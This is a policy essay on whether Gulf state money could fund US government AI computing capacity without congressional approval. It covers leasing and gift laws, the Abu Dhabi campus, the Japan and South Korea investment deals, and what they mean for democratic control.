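A majority can also block legislation the president wants, and in the new Senate it can reject his nominees. Warren has said that Congress shouldn't approve any cryptocurrency law that lets Trump and his family keep profiting from the industry. BIS must decide before 6 April whether to extend G42's licence-free status, which could be the first test on chips. For the first time since the 2025 agreement, committee chairs who oppose the policy will be able to question officials before they decide.

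## Could Gulf money pay for AI capacity that no legislature approves?

Gulf money already pays for private AI capacity without a vote in any legislature. Whether it could also pay for capacity that the US government uses depends on who owns the computers and how the government gets access to them. If an agency rents them, Congress votes only on the rent. To accept them as a gift, an agency needs a law that allows gifts, which some departments already have. A president could also choose what foreign public money builds. Japan and South Korea have agreed to this, but no Gulf state is publicly known to have.

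### Renting a data centre that Gulf money built

Suppose MGX and American partners build a data centre in Ohio, and two years later a federal agency rents part of it. The builders need investors, planning permission and a grid connection, but probably not clearance from CFIUS because, according to Dechert, expanding its authority over new construction is still under consideration. Congress has no role until the agency wants to pay the rent.

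The agency then needs an appropriation, but only for the rent, because the Antideficiency Act doesn't cover what a landlord has already spent at its own risk. OpenAI's reported 2025 contract with Oracle gives an idea of the sums. OpenAI agreed to pay $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity:

$300 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 4.5 gigawatts = about $13 billion per gigawatt per year

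At that price, an agency would pay $1.3 billion a year for 100 megawatts of capacity that cost about $5 billion to build and equip. Congress would vote each year on a sum equal to roughly a quarter of that cost, perhaps as one line in a much larger technology budget.

Federal budget rules make it hard to disguise a purchase as rent. An agency generally needs budget authority for the whole cost of a lease at the start if the payments it commits to exceed 90% of the asset's value. In this example the limit is $4.5 billion, or about three and a half years of rent (longer if some of the rent pays for power and staff). An agency could stay under the limit by signing one-year leases, or by buying a cloud service instead of leasing the machines.

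The type of contract also affects what Congress and federal agencies find out. When the General Services Administration, the government's main landlord, wants to lease a building for more than about $4 million a year, it needs approval from one committee in each chamber. Buying cloud computing requires no such approval. Landlords of high-security federal offices and contractors that do classified work must disclose foreign owners. But an agency that buys from a cloud company may never deal with the owner of the building that holds its data. Large cloud companies are Aligned's main customers, so a federal agency's data could already be in a building that MGX partly owns.

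The investors' agreements can stay secret, and only a few committees would see the details of a classified contract. No general law forbids the arrangement, but Congress could pass one. In 2018 it barred agencies from buying Huawei equipment and from contracting with companies that relied on it. A similar law could stop agencies from renting data centres in which a foreign government holds more than a certain share.

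Congress's control over spending gives it little say over an agency's use of AI if the agency pays almost nothing for it. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their AI models for $1. The companies and their investors absorbed the rest of the cost, and MGX was already one of OpenAI's investors. MGX had supplied only a small part of OpenAI's money, though, and software companies often discount heavily to win customers. Still, if the price rises after an agency has come to rely on the product, Congress has to choose between paying more and taking the product away.

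### Using the campus in Abu Dhabi

No US federal agency is publicly known to use the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The published terms don't rule out federal use, since the campus is meant for American cloud companies, some of which sell to the US government.

G42 owns and pays for the first part of the campus, called Stargate UAE, while American companies are expected to run the cloud services and AI models there, according to Chavez. The project needed the Emirati government's consent and American permission to export the chips. CFIUS has no role, because the campus isn't an American business. Congress would have to appropriate money for any computing time an agency bought, but the agency wouldn't need Congress's permission to use a site in the UAE.

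The Pentagon's purchasing rules offer some protection. Cloud contractors must normally keep the department's data in the United States or its territories, or on the department's premises, but a contracting officer can approve another location in writing. The executive branch wrote this rule and can change it. An intelligence agency would have to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of any significant activity at the campus. For an ordinary contract, Congress might learn the location only if a member asked.

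Much less is publicly known about security at the campus than about Microsoft's earlier deal with G42. Microsoft and G42 signed an assurance agreement, but Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE. He expected export licences to require activity logs, audits and a right for American officials to inspect. G42 hasn't needed a licence for AI chips since July 2026, so it is unclear what now obliges it to accept those terms.

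Congress could bar agencies from using the campus, but it couldn't keep the campus open if the UAE wanted to close it. In a dispute, the Emirati government could cut the power or send police into the building. The United States could stop new chips and software from reaching the site, which would hurt G42 but wouldn't help an agency that needed its data immediately.

### Giving money or computers to an agency

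Congress's limit on a program's budget would have little effect if the agency could add a foreign ruler's money to that budget. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act normally requires the agency to deposit such money in the Treasury, so it can keep a gift only if another law allows it.

The defense secretary can accept money, property and services from foreign governments. Donated money goes into the Defense Cooperation Account, as allies' cash did in the 1991 Gulf War, so the department can't spend it until Congress votes to allow it. The Pentagon can use donated property without such a vote, unless that would break a restriction Congress has already placed on the program. The secretary has to tell Congress about any conditions the donor attaches.

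A Gulf state has already given the Pentagon a major asset without Congress voting on whether to accept it. In May 2025 the department accepted a Boeing 747 from Qatar, worth about $400 million by most estimates, to serve as the president's aircraft. Once the government owned the plane, members of Congress could question the Air Force about the cost of refitting it.

AI chips are property too. Suppose the UAE gave the Pentagon 10,000 advanced chips and a building to run them in. At 2 kilowatts a chip they would draw 20 megawatts, and at $50 billion per gigawatt the gift would be worth about $1 billion. If electricity cost $80 per megawatt-hour, the yearly bill would be:

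20 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $80 = about $14 million

Congress would still control the money for power, staff and repairs, but a year's electricity would cost only 1.4% of the gift's value. Members who objected would have to stop funding a working machine that had cost taxpayers almost nothing.

The Commerce Department's gift law is looser about money, letting the secretary accept gifts that help the department's work and spend them without a new appropriation. The law doesn't mention foreign governments, so whether it covers them is debatable. A gift from the UAE would also create a conflict of interest, because the department decides which Emirati companies get AI chips. The rules are tighter for intelligence agencies, which can spend money from outside the budget only on activities they report to Congress.

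No Gulf state is publicly known to have given an American agency computing power for AI. A joint research program can come close to a gift, depending on who pays for what. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* names Japan as the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, the department's program to use AI in science. Neither country is giving the other anything if each pays for its own laboratories, but the department would need authority to accept computers that a partner paid for and the department would own.

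### Letting the president choose what foreign money builds

Japan's agreement with the United States gives an American president more control over foreign money than any published Gulf agreement does. In September 2025 Japan committed to provide $550 billion for American projects in return for lower tariffs. The Governments of Japan and the United States' *Memorandum of Understanding* names AI among the intended industries and sets out these steps:

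1. A committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends a project, after consulting a joint committee of both countries.
2. The president selects it.
3. Japan has at least 45 business days to provide the money. It can refuse, but it then gives up some of its returns, and the president may raise tariffs on Japanese goods.
4. The United States sets up a separate company or partnership for the project and manages it as general partner.

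The United States also intends to help projects get federal land, power and customers where feasible. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exaggerated when he said the president had "complete discretion" over where the money went (The Japan Times, 2025). Japan's negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, pointed out that Japan can't finance projects that break its laws or have nothing to do with Japan (The Japan Times, 2025).

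The United States profits without putting in capital. Suppose Japan provides $10 billion at 5% interest for a project with a 20-year life. In the first year, Japan's basic entitlement is $500 million of principal and $500 million of interest. The two countries split the project's income equally until each has received $1 billion, and the United States then takes 90% of the rest. If the project earned $3 billion that year, the United States would get $1.9 billion and Japan $1.1 billion.

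The agreement isn't legally binding, and most of the money will be debt. Akazawa said only 1% to 2% would be actual capital, according to The Star's *Japan's US$550-billion promise to Trump* (2026). That is $5.5 billion to $11 billion. The president is therefore mostly directing loans that the projects are supposed to repay, though he still chooses the projects.

South Korea promised $350 billion, with $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other industries, including AI. In March 2026, its National Assembly voted 226 to 8 for the law to carry out the pledge, about four months after receiving the bill. AP's *South Korean lawmakers pass law to manage Seoul's pledge of $350 billion* describes the bill as contested. A parliamentary committee must consent before the money goes to a project with weak commercial prospects, according to JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US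 strategic industries* (2026). Japan's cabinet cleared the way by amending an ordinance that governs a state-owned bank, according to Chou of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

| | Japan | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount promised | $550 billion | $350 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| What the investor wants in return | Lower tariffs | Lower tariffs | AI chips |
| Who chooses the projects | The US president | The US president, for the $200 billion outside shipbuilding | Emirati investors, as far as is publicly known |
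| Vote in the investor's parliament | None to enable the financing | Yes | None |
| Vote in the US Congress | None | None | None |

Korean legislators have therefore had more formal say than American legislators over this spending in the United States. One of the first projects is a $22.3 billion gas power plant in Texas, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as part of a plan to supply power for AI and other strategic industries. Its 6.5 gigawatts would exceed the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. Lee (2026), in *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects*, reports that the power is for data centres and that the contract to sell it should be final in 2027.

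Dina (2026) reports in *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* that Japan will provide up to $21 billion for two chip factories in New York, which the US government and Japanese interests will own together and GlobalFoundries will run. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala is a major shareholder in GlobalFoundries, which Fitzgerald (2026) calls UAE-backed in *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal*. The factories will make chips for cars, industrial equipment and communications networks, so they will add little AI capacity. But an Emirati fund can benefit from this kind of arrangement without promising any of the money.

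### Whether American law allows it

Just Security's *The $550 Billion Shadow Budget* (2025) argues that the Japanese arrangement breaks three laws. The US government would violate the Miscellaneous Receipts Act by keeping the money out of the Treasury, the Antideficiency Act by spending it without an appropriation, and the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 by setting up companies to do government work without permission from Congress.

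The administration's best precedent is a 2006 Justice Department opinion. Under the settlement of a trade dispute over timber, Canada was to pay $450 million to a private foundation for agreed causes in the United States. The department's lawyers decided that the US government hadn't received this money, because it kept no control over it after the settlement. Just Security replies that the president would control Japan's money throughout, since he chooses each project and the government manages it. This distinction is convincing, but the argument about government corporations is less certain, because the administration could set up the projects as partnerships and contend that the 1945 act doesn't cover them.

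The same test of control suggests the UAE's matching investment is probably lawful. If MGX chooses a site and pays its own contractors, no official receives or manages the money, even if the president asked for the investment. Just Security would go further and apply the deposit rule whenever the president decides which company gets foreign money. On that view, the UAE's investment could be unlawful if he had a contractual right to choose the data centres. The published summaries mention no such right, but the full agreement isn't public.

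If a Gulf state joined a fund like Japan's, CFIUS would be unlikely to constrain the investment, because the US government would control the fund as its general partner.

It is also unclear who could enforce the spending laws. A court will hear a case only from someone the arrangement has harmed, and a company that receives foreign money has no reason to sue. The American Bazaar describes the same difficulty with the Commerce Department's investments in quantum computing. Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that Congress had to fund those investments. A disappointed competitor might be able to sue, but the department could spend all the money before the case ended. In 2020 an appeals court let the House sue over President Trump's spending on a border wall, but the Supreme Court later set that ruling aside because the dispute was over. Nobody has faced criminal prosecution under the Antideficiency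 Act.

Congress could ask its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, for a legal opinion, as Just Security recommends. An adverse opinion wouldn't stop the payments, but it might worry investors, because a later administration might have to recover the money or cancel the contracts. A Gulf fund that buys ordinary shares doesn't face that risk, which is a good reason for it to avoid Japan's model.

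Members of Congress have begun to question the executive's other investments. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s investment deals draw congressional scrutiny* (2026) reports that they demanded details of the Pentagon's stakes in private companies, including a $1 billion investment in the weapons maker L3Harris. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Tariffs and the 2025 U.S.-Japan Framework Agreement* (2026) lists options that include limiting the president's power over tariffs and monitoring how officials carry out the deal with Japan.

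The Supreme Court removed some of the pressure on Japan and South Korea when it struck down the emergency tariffs that had pushed them to make their promises. However, the administration has opened new trade investigations that include both countries. The UAE's bargain depends on export controls rather than those tariffs, and Congress clearly did authorise the controls.

### How far the Saudi precedents apply

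Gulf investment in AI most resembles the Saudi payments of the 1980s in what the two sides gain. A president gets something without having to persuade Congress to fund it, and a Gulf ruler earns goodwill in Washington. A bargain is also just as hard to prove. Robert McFarlane denied asking for the Saudi money. Officials today can say that the UAE invests for profit and gets chips because it is a good ally, and both statements may be true.

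The largest difference from the Nicaraguan case is that Congress had banned American support for the Contras' war. It hasn't banned private AI data centres, or refused to fund a government data centre that Gulf investors then built. The two cases would be much more alike if Congress rejected an agency's request for an AI computing centre and the agency then accepted one from Abu Dhabi.

Congress learned of the Saudi payments to the Contras years later, but MGX announces many of its investments. It usually keeps the terms private, such as how much it paid and what rights it received. Members of Congress can therefore object to an AI deal while it is happening, but they may not know enough to say what is wrong with it.

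The Saudi payments were also gifts. A donor has influence mainly while the recipient needs more money, as in Syria, where Saudi Arabia wanted a say in the program it was funding. A shareholder keeps its votes and contractual rights after the money is spent. But shareholders also want their investments to make money, so an investor like MGX, which has a large paper gain on Anthropic, has a reason not to push a company into decisions that would scare off customers or other investors.

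Private ownership also weakens the comparison. The Contras used Saudi money to fight a war the White House wanted. A private data centre serves whoever pays, and the government has no special claim on it. A gift of computers to the Pentagon would be different, because the government would own them and decide how to use them. The 1991 Gulf War is a closer precedent for that case than Nicaragua.

The Contras also depended on Saudi Arabia far more than American AI companies depend on the Gulf. Saudi Arabia gave the Contras more than Congress had allowed for fiscal 1984, while Gulf investors probably supplied only a few percent of American AI spending in 2026.

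### Does this weaken democratic control?

The argument that it could starts with Congress having less say when an agency rents a computing centre than when it builds one. If an agency asks for $5 billion to build a centre, members can attach safety conditions, such as requiring outside experts to test AI models before the agency uses them, setting aside computing time for safety research, or demanding strong protection against theft of the models. If the agency rents a finished centre, Congress can still attach conditions to how the agency uses it, but it is too late to influence the design, and some protections are much cheaper to build in than to add later.

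CFIUS can't fill this gap. If an AI model would be just as dangerous under American ownership, the danger doesn't come from the investor, so CFIUS has no basis for demanding safety tests.

This argument is persuasive for capacity that the government would otherwise have had to build. It is much weaker for private data centres, because Congress doesn't vote on those even when Americans pay for them. Members who want safety conditions on all large AI systems would need a general law, because blocking Gulf investors wouldn't impose such conditions.

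Defenders of Gulf investment reply that American capital markets are open to everyone. That is a fair answer when MGX buys Anthropic shares on the stock market, on the same terms as a pension fund and with very few votes. It doesn't answer objections to the chips-for-investment agreement, because an ordinary investor can't ask the president for access to restricted technology in return for investing. Chou sees Japan's agreement as a powerful way to achieve both countries' industrial and security aims faster, but even if he is right about the benefits, Congress could have voted on the terms.

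Another reply is that companies could replace the Gulf's money, and for the industry as a whole the figures support this. The Congressional Research Service (2026) estimates that major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and that AI investment in the United States would reach nearly $600 billion in 2026. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference of about $180 billion is seven times the high estimate of what Gulf investors supplied. Gulf money would be harder to replace for a company that needed funding during a market slump, or for a project like the one in France, where MGX owns 70%.

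This reply also weakens its supporters' case for sending chips to Abu Dhabi. If American companies could easily raise the money elsewhere, the United States gained little from the UAE's promise to invest, and the case has to rest on something else, such as keeping the UAE away from Chinese technology.

The best counterargument is that Congress can regulate AI without paying for it. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Khawam counts four comprehensive laws since 1949 controlling exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Congress also reversed a president's policy on technology exports in its defence bill for fiscal 1999. Worried about technology reaching China, it put commercial satellites back under the stricter rules for weapons. The EU's AI Act regulates AI directly by placing duties on the developers of the most capable models, whoever finances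 them.

But regulating takes more votes than refusing money. Either chamber can block a new appropriation by not passing it, while a law to restrict chip exports or require safety tests must pass both chambers and survive a possible veto. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 could therefore refuse to fund an agency's use of the Abu Dhabi campus, but without Trump's signature or many Republican votes, they couldn't stop the chips from going there.
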